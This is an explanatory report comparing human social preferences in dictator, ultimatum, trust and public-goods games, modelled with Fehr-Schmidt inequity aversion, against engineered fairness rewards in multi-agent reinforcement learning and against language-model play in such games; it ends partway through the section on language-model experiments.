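# Social preferences of language-model agents in economic games, compared with engineered social rewards

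## What is a social preference, and how do economic games measure one?

An agent has a social preference if its choices depend on what others receive as well as on what it receives itself. Such a preference can lead to generosity towards a stranger or spite towards a rival. Economists look for social preferences with small games played for real money. The rules are simple enough that anyone can work out what a purely selfish player would do, so researchers can identify choices that differ from selfish play and try to explain them.

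Researchers now have artificial agents play the same games. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often share money in them, although their training objective contains no term for fairness. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, designers have tried to produce the same behaviour by adding a fairness term to the reward. Comparing the two requires a common measure. A natural candidate is the utility function that Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* to explain how people play.

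### Four games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. If the sum is 100 and the dictator gives g, the dictator keeps 100 − g and the recipient gets g. A selfish dictator gives nothing. In Engel's 2011 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments), dictators gave about 28% on average, and 36% of them gave nothing.

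In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers next to nothing. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. Offers shrink somewhat as the sum grows, but not by enough to match the selfish prediction. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in Indonesia with a stake worth three months' income, where offers below a fifth of the sum were also very rare.

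Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. Two players start with $10 each. The trustor sends some amount t, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. The trustor ends with 10 − t plus whatever comes back, and the trustee with 10 + 3t minus whatever he returns. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish trustor who expects this sends nothing, and together they forgo up to $20. Yet 30 of the 32 trustors in their experiment sent money, $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). Reputation cannot explain this, because the players interacted only once, under what EconPort's online handbook entry *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* describes as a double-blind protocol with complete anonymity. Trustees in such experiments typically return a little over a third of what they receive, so the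 trustor roughly breaks even.

A public-goods game has more players and no turns. Each of n players holds an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a factor greater than one and smaller than n, and pays everyone an equal share of the result, whatever they put in. A player's payoff is therefore

what the player kept + (multiplier × total contributions) / n.

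Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game with seven language-model agents, each given 20 tokens per round, and a multiplier of 1.6. The agents could also split up between two separate funds, but the figures here assume that all seven chose the same one. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, returns to the player who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each gets 20. A free-rider is a player who takes a share of the common good while contributing little or nothing. If one player contributes nothing and the other six contribute everything, the free-rider gets 47.4 tokens and each contributor gets 27.4.

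The selfish choice is to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. People start by contributing well above that, then give less as the rounds go on. Across many such experiments, Fehr and Schmidt found that an average of 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round. Fehr and Schmidt chose that round because players' choices can no longer affect later rounds and because players understand the game best by then.

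### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

Fehr and Schmidt explain all this with inequity aversion, a social preference that counts differences between one's own payoff and others' payoffs as a loss. With two players, someone who gets x while the other gets y has utility

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. The envy weight α sets how much it hurts to have less than the other player, and the guilt weight β sets how much it hurts to have more. A selfish player has both at zero. With n players, the formula compares player i with every other player in turn and averages the penalties:

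U_i = x_i − α_i/(n − 1) · Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i/(n − 1) · Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0), with both sums over all j ≠ i.

Inequality between two other people does not enter at all. Fehr and Schmidt call the preference self-centred for that reason.

Fehr and Schmidt add two restrictions. Envy weighs at least as much as guilt (α ≥ β), which fits survey evidence on how people rank unequal outcomes, and β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β equal to 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink his lead by a dollar, which they consider implausible. α has no such upper limit. At α = 4, a player who is behind will pay a dollar to take $1.25 away from the player who is ahead, and some people behave like that. Fehr and Schmidt also believe that some people have a negative β and enjoy being ahead, but leave them out because they hardly change the outcome of the games studied.

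A dictator who divides 100 and gives away g, up to 50, has utility (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g). Each extra unit she gives costs her 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 2β to her. If β exceeds 0.5, she gives until the split is even and then stops, because giving more would cost her money and put her behind. If β is lower, she gives nothing. Many people don't fit this prediction of half or nothing. In one well-known experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave something strictly in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the problem and suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the size of the lead. This change allows for intermediate gifts, but a single number can then no longer describe guilt.

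A responder who is offered a share s of less than half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) if she accepts. If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is zero. She therefore rejects any offer below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is a quarter when α = 0.5, a third when α = 1, and about 44% when α = 4. It stays below one half however large α grows, so she always accepts an even split. Her guilt weight does not affect the threshold.

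In a public-goods game with seven players and a multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returns 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to every player. The most favourable case for cooperation is when the other six contribute everything. If the seventh player then holds back a token, he gains 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 tokens, but he also moves one token further ahead of everyone else, and guilt lowers his utility by β. He therefore contributes fully only if β is at least 0.77. A dictator who splits 100 evenly has shown only that her β is above 0.5, and with β = 0.6 she would contribute nothing in this public-goods game.

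The outcome is worse if even one of the seven is a selfish player who keeps everything. The contributors then have less than that player and can narrow the gap by giving less, so envy and money both give them a reason to cut their contributions. When α is at least as large as β, Fehr and Schmidt's conditions leave only one equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own move). In it, all seven contribute zero, including the six who care a great deal about equality.

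Players cooperate more when they can punish each other. Fehr and Gächter let players spend money after each round to reduce the payoffs of others, and about 80% of them contributed everything in the final round, though the same people had mostly contributed little or nothing without that option. A selfish player would never pay to punish, but an envious one will because it lowers the free-rider's payoff toward her own, and the threat keeps others contributing. So a high α makes cooperation harder without punishment and easier with it.

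### Why a generous choice does not prove a preference

Researchers infer α and β from people's choices, but the same choice can have other causes. Ultimatum offers are the clearest case, since a proposer may offer more only for fear of rejection. Fehr and Schmidt sketch a rough population in which 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter of the money, 30% on at least a third and 10% on at least 44%. A wholly selfish proposer who meets one of them at random does best by offering a third. Offering a quarter leaves the proposer 75% of the money with a 60% chance of acceptance, for an expected 45%. Offering a third leaves 67% with a 90% chance, for an expected 60%. Offering 44% is safe but leaves only 56%. The selfish offer of a third looks generous to an observer who ignores the responder's power to reject it.

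In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the offer, and average giving is 28%, compared with 40% in the ultimatum game. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different people, but it suggests that a fair part of the ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection.

In the trust game, a trustor may send money because she hopes for a return, not out of kindness. If she sends t, a trustee with β above 0.5 evens out the payoffs by sending back 2t. A selfish trustor who thinks more than half of trustees are like that therefore expects to gain by sending money. To separate the motives, experimenters compare trust games with dictator games that have identical payoffs but no second move. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, report that two earlier studies using this design traced only a relatively small part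 of the money sent to expected returns. In their own experiment, however, expectations of a return accounted for most of the variance in trust, although unconditional kindness also mattered. Trustors lost money on average in the original experiment and in many since, but that does not rule out hope as a motive, because people can hope for more than they get. We cannot tell from the $5.16 alone how much of the money was sent out of kindness.

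People may also give because of a norm, a shared rule about what one ought to do in a given situation, which they can follow without caring how the recipient fares. Dictator giving is sensitive to details that leave the payoffs unchanged. It falls by about half under double-blind procedures, and in one experiment it rose from 18% to 27% when dictators learned the recipient's family name. Giving also depends on the other options available. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data and found that people give significantly less when they may also take money from the other player. Someone who preferred giving 20 to giving nothing has no obvious reason to withdraw the gift because taking has become possible. Part of the drop may come from people who gave nothing before and now take, but the result is hard to reconcile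 with the view that a gift reflects a stable taste for equality.

Generosity also varies with where people live. *Social preferences across different populations*, a review of ultimatum and dictator experiments, describes field studies in which people from communities with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both games. This would fit the idea that people learn a convention for dealing with strangers. However, the review also notes that Engel's pooled dictator results look somewhat different.

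A player may also misread the game. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that inexperienced proposers offer more in the ultimatum game, and other experiments show that experienced players contribute less in public-goods games. Some early generosity could be confusion that wears off, but both patterns could also arise because players learn about each other. In a survey of public-goods experiments, Chaudhuri (2025) describes many participants as conditional cooperators, whose contributions rise and fall with what they expect the group to give. Such a player contributes less after others give less than she expected, even though her preferences haven't changed. Expectations may also explain framing effects. People cooperate more in a one-shot dilemma when it is called the "community game" than when it is called the "Wall Street game", and Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the friendlier name makes players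 more optimistic about each other.

Rejections should be interpreted with the same caution. In an experiment by Blount, responders demanded more when a human proposer had chosen the split than when a random device had. The source of the offer would not matter if α measured only dislike of getting less than the other player, so α evidently also reflects some anger at being treated badly.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because selfish-looking play can hide a social preference, as in the public-goods case with one free-rider. Markets can hide it more thoroughly. Roth and colleagues had nine proposers bid for the acceptance of one responder, and in all four countries studied, the bidding had reduced the proposers' share to nothing after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this result for any values of α and β, because no single bidder can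 bring about an equal outcome by holding back. A researcher therefore can't infer anyone's preferences from this game alone.

The human benchmarks are therefore less fixed than they look. *Cultures of Kindness*, by Johnson and Mislin, pooled 84 runs of the trust game and attributed about 40% of the variance in the amounts sent to changes in the experimental protocol. Their larger study, *Trust games* (2011), covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depended significantly on whether payment was random and on whether the partner was simulated. An artificial agent that matches a human average such as 28% or 40% has therefore matched how people behave under particular procedures, and that average can change with the protocol.

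Fehr and Schmidt propose estimating a person's α and β in one experiment, then checking whether they predict what that person does in another. This is a better test than any single game because, if the person's choices in the first experiment came from a norm about splitting windfalls or a fear of rejection, the estimates would be unlikely to predict their choices in the second.

### Engineered rewards and emergent preferences

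With people, α and β are always guesses from behaviour. With a reinforcement learner, a designer can simply write them in. Such a learner acts in an environment, receives a reward r after each step, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so as to raise the expected sum of future rewards,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the designers put into r. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put the Fehr-Schmidt penalties there, with an adjustment for games in which players collect their rewards at different moments. This is an engineered social reward: a term that designers write into a learning agent's reward and that depends on other agents' outcomes or behaviour. Nobody has to infer the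 weights, since the designers chose them. The open question is what behaviour the agent will learn from them.

A language model learns its behaviour in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, which includes many examples of people dividing things and arguing about who deserves what. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text. In preference tuning, people (or other models standing in for them) compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. "Preference" here refers to the raters' judgements about the quality of answers.

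Preference tuning often uses reinforcement learning, but the reward scores a piece of text as a whole. It has no term for the gap between two players' payoffs, though raters may like answers that sound generous. This report uses "emergent preference" to mean a regular tendency in a model's choices that comes from its general training, with no reward term for it. A model trained this way shows an emergent preference if it repeatedly divides money evenly.

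Experimenters can at least avoid writing a social preference into the prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents the rules and the history of play and deliberately did not suggest what to aim for. The agents' choices under such a prompt still have all the ambiguities of human choices, and only further experiments can settle whether one α and one β could describe a language model across several games.

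## How is inequity aversion coded into a learning agent, and when does it work?

Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents with the Fehr-Schmidt penalties in sequential social dilemmas, which are multi-step games where selfish policies benefit each agent but leave the group worse off. Much of the later work on engineered social rewards uses their agent as a baseline or tries to fix its flaws.

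### Two dilemmas on a grid

In their two games, Cleanup and Harvest, five agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. Each agent observes only a window of 15 by 15 squares.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow. Each episode (one complete play of the game) starts with the river this polluted, so an agent has to clean it before any can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. Cleanup is a public-goods game in which contributing takes time and a learned skill instead of a single decision.

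In Harvest, apples are present from the start, but agents can deplete them by taking them too fast. The probability that an empty square regrows its apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 5% per step with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. Eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for the rest of the episode, so agents cooperate by leaving apples uneaten.

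Agents in both games can also fine each other with a beam that costs the shooter 1 and the target 50.

Hughes and colleagues checked that these games are real dilemmas by training some agents that couldn't clean, or some that couldn't pick apples where few were left. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned for each possible number of cooperators. A group of cooperators earned more than a group of defectors, but individual agents still had a reason to defect. Ordinary learners, rewarded only for their own apples, did badly in both games.

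### From a final payoff to a running trace

The Fehr-Schmidt utility takes one payoff per player, whereas a grid game produces a stream of rewards. If a designer added up everyone's apples at the end of the episode and applied the penalties once, the agent would receive a single number after hundreds of steps, with very little to indicate which of its actions had caused it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

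Comparing rewards at every step fails for a different reason. Suppose two agents share a tree that yields one apple per step. If they take turns, one gets 1 and the other gets 0 at each step, so the gap between them is always 1. The gap is also always 1 if one agent takes every apple, so the penalties would be based on the same gap in both cases.

Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent a trace, a running total of its rewards that fades over time. After step t, agent j's trace is

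e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t−1) + r_j(t),

where r_j(t) is the reward that j has just received, γ is the discount factor and λ is a further decay setting. Take a combined decay γλ of 0.95, purely as an illustration. An apple then adds 1 to the trace at first, 0.95 one step later and about 0.6 after ten steps. With the shared tree, turn-taking now produces a gap of about 0.5, while a monopolist's lead grows to 20.

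The traces then take the place of the payoffs in the two penalties. In the form in which Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, restate it, the subjective reward of agent i in a group of N is

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0), with both sums over all j ≠ i.

The agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of u instead of r. It also observes every agent's trace. The first term counts an apple once, when the agent eats it, but the penalties apply at every step while the gap lasts.

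Because of this repetition, the weights mean something different from the static ones. In a search over values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A guilt weight of 0.05 looks negligible, since a Fehr-Schmidt dictator needs more than 0.5 before she gives anything. But consider an agent that is ahead of all four others and eats one more apple. With the illustrative decay of 0.95, this apple costs 0.05 in guilt at the first step, 0.0475 at the second, about 0.045 at the third, and so on, for a total of

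0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1.

The guilt cancels the whole value of the apple, though the total falls to about 0.84 if the learner discounts later penalties with γ = 0.99. So a per-step weight of 0.05 corresponds to a static weight of about 1, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausibly high for people. The total also depends heavily on the decay. The same 0.05 adds up to 0.5 with a decay of 0.9 and to 5 with a decay of 0.99, so we can't judge the strength of the guilt from β alone.

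Envy at α = 5 is far stronger. An agent that trails one rival by ten apples in the trace loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 per step because of that rival alone, which is more than it could earn by eating. If it gives up 1 unit of reward to fine the rival, the rival's trace drops by 50 and the gap disappears at once. Fining becomes attractive because it is the quickest way to remove a large penalty, even though the formula contains no instruction to punish.

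### What the agents learned

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately, and each one worked well in only one of the games.

In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term solved the problem through a division of labour. Two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, while the other three ate apples and cleaned little. The group as a whole collected many apples. Agents with the envy term did no better than ordinary learners.

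In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than ordinary learners. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among five was enough. It fined agents that took too much, and they learned to leave apples unpicked. But the fines also reduced the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues describe the gap between the apples eaten and the reward left after fines as huge, similar to the losses when people punish each other in laboratory games.

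Their explanation is that a penalty works only if the useful action reduces it. A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples grow for the others, and the agent soon learns this by trial and error. An envious agent can reduce its penalty by fining others or by going to eat, neither of which cleans the river. In Harvest, guilt depends on who happened to find apples recently, which changes quickly and has little to do with whether a patch is running out. A fine for overharvesting comes immediately, and the offender can avoid it by holding back.

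In a further experiment, Hughes and colleagues kept the penalties the same but delivered them late. Guilt then stopped helping in Cleanup, and envy stopped helping in Harvest. This supports the idea that timing matters, since a delay should have mattered less if the penalties worked only by making the final outcome more equal. They appear to work by replacing a distant loss (a dirty river, an empty patch) with an immediate one that the learning algorithm can connect to a recent action.

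A small two-player dictator game also tested whether the agents would behave like human dictators. One agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends its uneaten apples to the other agent's room. Ordinary learners never had a reason to press it. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although this could only reduce their own harvest. In another version, the poorer agent can destroy the richer agent's remaining apples without gaining any itself, and envious agents did so. The same formula produces generosity or spite, depending on which term is active.

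### Free-riders, fines and empty fields

The success in Cleanup has a condition attached: most of the group must be guilty. A short argument by Hughes and colleagues explains why. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c. If x of N agents cooperate, the average is d − (d − c)x/N, so a defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)x/N. Guilt costs the defector β times this lead, where β now stands for the weight accumulated over the short run, like the total of 1 above. Cooperators are below average and pay no guilt. Cooperation therefore pays better than defection when

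β · x/N > 1.

With an accumulated weight of 2, at least half the group must already be cooperating for inequity aversion to work. When few agents cooperate, a defector is barely ahead of anyone and incurs almost no penalty. Early exploration in Cleanup produces several agents that clean, which gets the group past this threshold, whereas agents in Harvest first learn to eat quickly.

The same reasoning explains why Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". A selfish newcomer has no guilt penalty for being ahead, so it can eat the apples that others' cleaning produces. The guilty agents do not retaliate, because the guilt penalty is zero for anyone who is behind. Adding an envy term would give them a reason to fine the newcomer, but the fines would reduce rewards. In a mixed group, the designer would also have to decide how many agents should have each term, and Hughes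 and colleagues list group composition as one more setting to get right.

Strong guilt can fail even without an exploiter, since an agent can also remove its lead by not eating. Mohamed and colleagues found this when they rebuilt the agent with a different learning algorithm. With a strong guilt weight, the agents harvested nothing in any trial run of Cleanup, which left them all equal at zero. Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak penalty instead, and the benefit then depended on group size. Three inequity-averse agents collected 820 apples between them, against 373 for ordinary learners, and five collected 964 against 248. With seven agents the figures were 345 and 313, a difference well within the spread between runs.

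The results in Harvest were worse still. Groups of seven inequity-averse agents ended with an average total of −1,935, compared with 211 for ordinary learners. Only the beam can produce a negative total, so some of these groups must have spent much of their time fining each other. Results varied enormously between runs, and the learning algorithm, map and group size all differed from the original experiment, so this doesn't directly refute the earlier finding that a single envious agent kept order in a group of five. It does suggest that envy can help when one agent has it but become destructive when all of them do, because every agent that falls behind has a reason to fire the beam.

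### Other ways to write a social reward

Inequity aversion is one of several social terms that designers have tried. In the table below, ē is the average trace of the other agents, c and w are weights, φ is an angle, s is the weight an agent gives itself, and R is an agent's sum of discounted future rewards.

| Social term | What agent i maximises | What it needs to know about others |
|---|---|---|
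| Prosocial reward | r_i + c · ē | Rewards |
| Social value orientation, weighted form | r_i + w · (cos φ · e_i + sin φ · ē) | Rewards |
| Social value orientation, angle form | r_i − w · (distance between φ and arctan(ē/e_i)) | Rewards |
| Inequity aversion | r_i − envy penalty − guilt penalty | Rewards |
| Altruism with fairness (two agents) | (s · R_i^ρ + (1 − s) · R_j^ρ)^(1/ρ) | Future rewards |
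| Social influence | r_i + bonus for influencing what others do | Actions |

Mohamed and colleagues trace the idea of a purely prosocial agent to Peysakhovich and Lerer. Such an agent is rewarded for the others' gains as well as its own, regardless of how the others' gains are divided among them or compare with its own. It readily cleans, but nothing in its reward corrects an unfair division. In Cleanup with five agents, prosocial learners with access to everyone's rewards produced 1,530 apples, compared with 964 for the inequity-averse group. But the poorest prosocial agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

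Social value orientation comes from social psychology and describes how a person weighs their own outcome against someone else's. In the weighted form, 0° means that only one's own outcome counts, and 45° means that both count equally. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses the angle form, which measures the ratio of the others' trace to the agent's own and penalises any departure from the target. A target of 45° means equality, which an agent can reach by lowering the others' outcomes, as it can under inequity aversion. The two forms reward quite different behaviour, so a reader told that an agent "has a social value orientation of 45°" needs to know which formula the designers used.

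*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines the two motives. In its formula, ρ sets how much equality matters. At ρ = 1 the agent maximises a simple weighted sum, and as ρ falls, unequal outcomes lose value. For Cleanup, the paper uses s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these settings, an outcome of 4 apples each is worth 4. If the other agent gets 10 and this one gets nothing, the outcome is worth about 1.7, and the reverse is worth 0.02. The agent therefore prefers an equal split of 8 apples to one agent getting all 10, and it least prefers getting all 10 itself. The formula also uses future rewards instead of the trace, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples that will follow.

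Wei and colleagues tested this with two agents in a harder Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The combined agents both did their share of the cleaning in nine of ten runs. The inequity-averse agents did so in only two, and in most of their other runs one agent cleaned while the other free-rode. These pairs reduced the gap mainly because the free-rider left some of the apples, which made the outcome more equal without producing more food. The combined agents earned more than twice as much in total. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, more altruism led to more cleaning, while with more weight on fairness the agents divided the same amount of cleaning more evenly.

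In Harvest, the combined agents also did best, and the inequity-averse pair earned slightly less than a purely selfish one. But that comparison used a single random seed, and a test with two agents is weak evidence of how a utility would work in a larger group. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tend not to punish free-riders. This fits the formula, since an altruistic agent loses utility when its punishment takes 50 from another agent, but it means guilty agents can still be exploited.

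Jaques and colleagues use a social influence bonus, which rewards an agent for causing changes in what other agents do. In one variant, the agent learns to predict the others from their observed actions and never needs their rewards, which the other terms in the table require. But the agent earns the bonus whether its influence helps or harms the others, so the bonus is a social preference in this comparison only if the game happens to make influencing others also benefit them.

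### When agents can't see each other's rewards

Inequity-averse agents need to observe each other's rewards. Designers can easily copy these from one agent to another in a simulation, but the requirement is a serious limitation elsewhere. Competing manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to publish their cars' reward functions. Mohamed and colleagues try to remove the requirement by letting each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience.

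Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. This estimate goes into the trace and the penalties as before. It matches the other agent's true reward only if both agents earn the same reward for the same event. The method also needs every agent's observations and actions during training, so little besides the rewards can stay private.

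Mohamed and colleagues add a second component, called a look-ahead, to address a weakness of the original design. A trace contains only past rewards, so an agent that has spent the last fifty steps cleaning looks very poor even if apples are about to grow for it. Another agent that has just eaten then incurs a guilt penalty for a gap that will partly close by itself, and may stop eating. Most reinforcement learners of this kind contain a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come from a given position. The look-ahead applies the agent's own critic to the other agent's position and adds the result to the other agent's trace.

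The following table shows the main results in Cleanup with five agents, all of which observed the full map. The figures are averages over eight runs.

| Learner | Sees others' rewards | Apples, whole group | Apples, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | No | 248 | 5 |
| Prosocial | Yes | 1,530 | 0 |
| Social value orientation | Yes | 1,405 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | Yes | 964 | 96 |
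| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | No | 1,353 | 252 |

Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards produced more than the original agents, which saw the true rewards, and they shared the result far more evenly. Each agent took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The higher yield probably came from the look-ahead rather than the estimates. The look-ahead roughly doubled the estimating agents' yield, so without it they would have done worse than the agents that saw the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues say they haven't tested their explanations directly.

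The look-ahead was also fragile. When each agent could observe only the 15-by-15 window around itself, as in the original experiments, the harvest under inequity aversion with estimated rewards fell to zero apples. Giving the agents a memory raised it to only about 400. The reward estimates still correlated almost perfectly with the true rewards (0.98 to 0.99). Without the look-ahead, the same agents collected 111 apples. Agents with access to the true rewards collected 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it. The critic had learned to value positions from its own limited view, but the other agent's window showed a different part of the map. The agents therefore responded to the critic's errors as if they were real inequality.

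A prosocial version still worked under the restriction, collecting about 1,280 apples, when the estimates influenced the size of each learning update instead of the reward. A benevolent term only adds up other agents' gains, so a wrong estimate makes learning noisier. With inequity aversion in the reward, a wrong estimate can reverse who seems to be ahead, and the agent is then penalized for doing the right thing. Designers who can't be sure what the agents will see therefore have a reason to prefer a simple benevolent term, even though the agents then divide the work less fairly.

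In Harvest, prosocial learners with true rewards collected 657 apples, about three times as many as ordinary learners, but a single agent ate about 560 of them. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control that rescaled each agent's own reward without using any information about the others. Those agents collected 302 apples, compared with 211 for ordinary learners, and the poorest agent did better than under any of the social terms. Some of the improvement credited to a social preference may therefore come from changing the size of the reward.

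### When the agents are unequal

An inequity-averse agent treats every gap in reward as a sign that somebody has behaved badly or well. This makes some sense if all agents have the same opportunities. Demir and colleagues study a case where they don't. In their version of Harvest, five agents earn 1.5 per apple and five earn 0.5, and the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

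The low earners fell behind even when everyone behaved identically, and the reward terms meant to promote cooperation gave them a reason to withdraw or attack. With inequity aversion, their penalties became so large and so hard to avoid that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With the angle form of social value orientation, the low earners kept playing but aimed their beams specifically at the high earners, since taking a richer agent out of the game brings the ratio closer to 45°.

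Demir and colleagues explain the error with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If the first offender stays silent and the repeat offender betrays him, the first offender gets three years and the repeat offender gets five. If we compare only the raw sentences, the betrayed prisoner is better off and should feel guilty. The comparison is correct only if we measure each sentence against what that prisoner could have received. Three years is the worst possible outcome for the first offender, and five is the best possible outcome for the repeat offender.

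Their main remedy follows from this. They rescale each trace by the agent's own history,

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far),

and apply the penalties to ê. They also give each type of agent its own multiplier on the social term, so that those with more power over the environment face a stricter standard. Finally, agents use only the traces of those they can see, plus older estimates that these neighbours pass on. With all three changes, both types of agent in Harvest took an active part, and the low earners no longer singled out the high earners. The changes also helped in Coins, a game with two agents in which taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent points. There, ordinary inequity aversion led to partial cooperation and the corrected version led both agents to take only their own coins.

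The experiments test the three changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Another weakness is that the rescaling uses the highest trace an agent has reached, which may be far below what it could have reached with a fair chance. An agent that has never had more than a few apples counts as fully satisfied when it has a few. The agents also still depend on others to disclose how well they are doing, even if only to those nearby.

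Mohamed and colleagues ran a milder test of inequality by letting two of five agents in Cleanup value each apple at 2 instead of 1. None of their learners took account of the difference, even those that could see the true rewards. The two agents each ate about as many apples as the others did, so each ended with about twice the reward. Whether this is unfair depends on whether fairness concerns apples or the satisfaction they bring. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, whoever chooses the units of x and y decides this.

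### Where the weights come from

All these terms need numerical values, which designers usually find by trying many and keeping the best. Values tuned for one task do not carry over well to another. Demir and colleagues settled on an envy weight of α = 3 in Harvest but α = 0.05 in Coins, a sixtyfold difference, with β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 respectively. They also set multipliers between 4 and 13.5 by hand for the different types of agent, so this fix for unequal agents requires knowing in advance which agents have the advantage.

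Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, propose to measure the weight in people instead. They took public data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too, and who rated their happiness every few choices. They used a regression to estimate how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered participants' happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. The difference, 1.118 points of happiness, served as the guilt coefficient for two artificial agents in a similar lottery game. Whenever the choosing agent gambled and its partner got less than the lottery's expected value, the agent lost 1.118 times the shortfall. This penalty represents guilt about having caused a loss and does not depend on who has more, so the coefficient does not measure β.

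Agents trained with the human-derived guilt coefficient chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% of the human participants. The rate was 10.1% with no guilt, 15.0% with a coefficient of 0.5, and 39.8% with a coefficient of 1. Mehta and Shah conclude that the human-derived value aligns the agents with people better than values picked by a designer. The agents with this value also had the lowest total return of the four groups.

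The estimate behind this result is very weak. Its standard error is 7.39, so the data are compatible with any coefficient from about −13 to +16. Mehta and Shah report that it is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat it as a starting assumption, not an established effect. The units also don't match. The regression yields points of happiness per bad outcome, but the agent's reward multiplies the coefficient by a shortfall in money, and nothing in the method converts one into the other. The safe rate rises steeply around a coefficient of 1, so any number slightly above 1 would probably have landed near the human rate. With only one training run per coefficient, the close match could easily be a coincidence.

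## How do language models play dictator, ultimatum and trust games?

Researchers infer a language model's social preferences from its choices, as they do with people, because nobody sets a guilt weight in the model. They describe a game in text, ask the model for a decision, and compare its answers with human play. The results differ greatly between models, and the same model may give away almost everything in one role and very little in another.

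### A game in a prompt

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran a typical ultimatum game experiment. They told a model that it had $10 to distribute between itself and a person, and that both would get nothing if the person declined its proposal. The model had to answer with a short rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to give. They asked the same question 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers can differ because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and picks among them partly at random.

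Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* that each model effectively acts as a single subject. Fifty answers from one model are therefore not like the answers of fifty people. Araujo and Uhlig cut their repetitions per condition from 100 to 50 because the answers varied so little. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) adds that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. Extra repetitions therefore give a more exact average for one model under one wording, but don't show what another wording would have produced.

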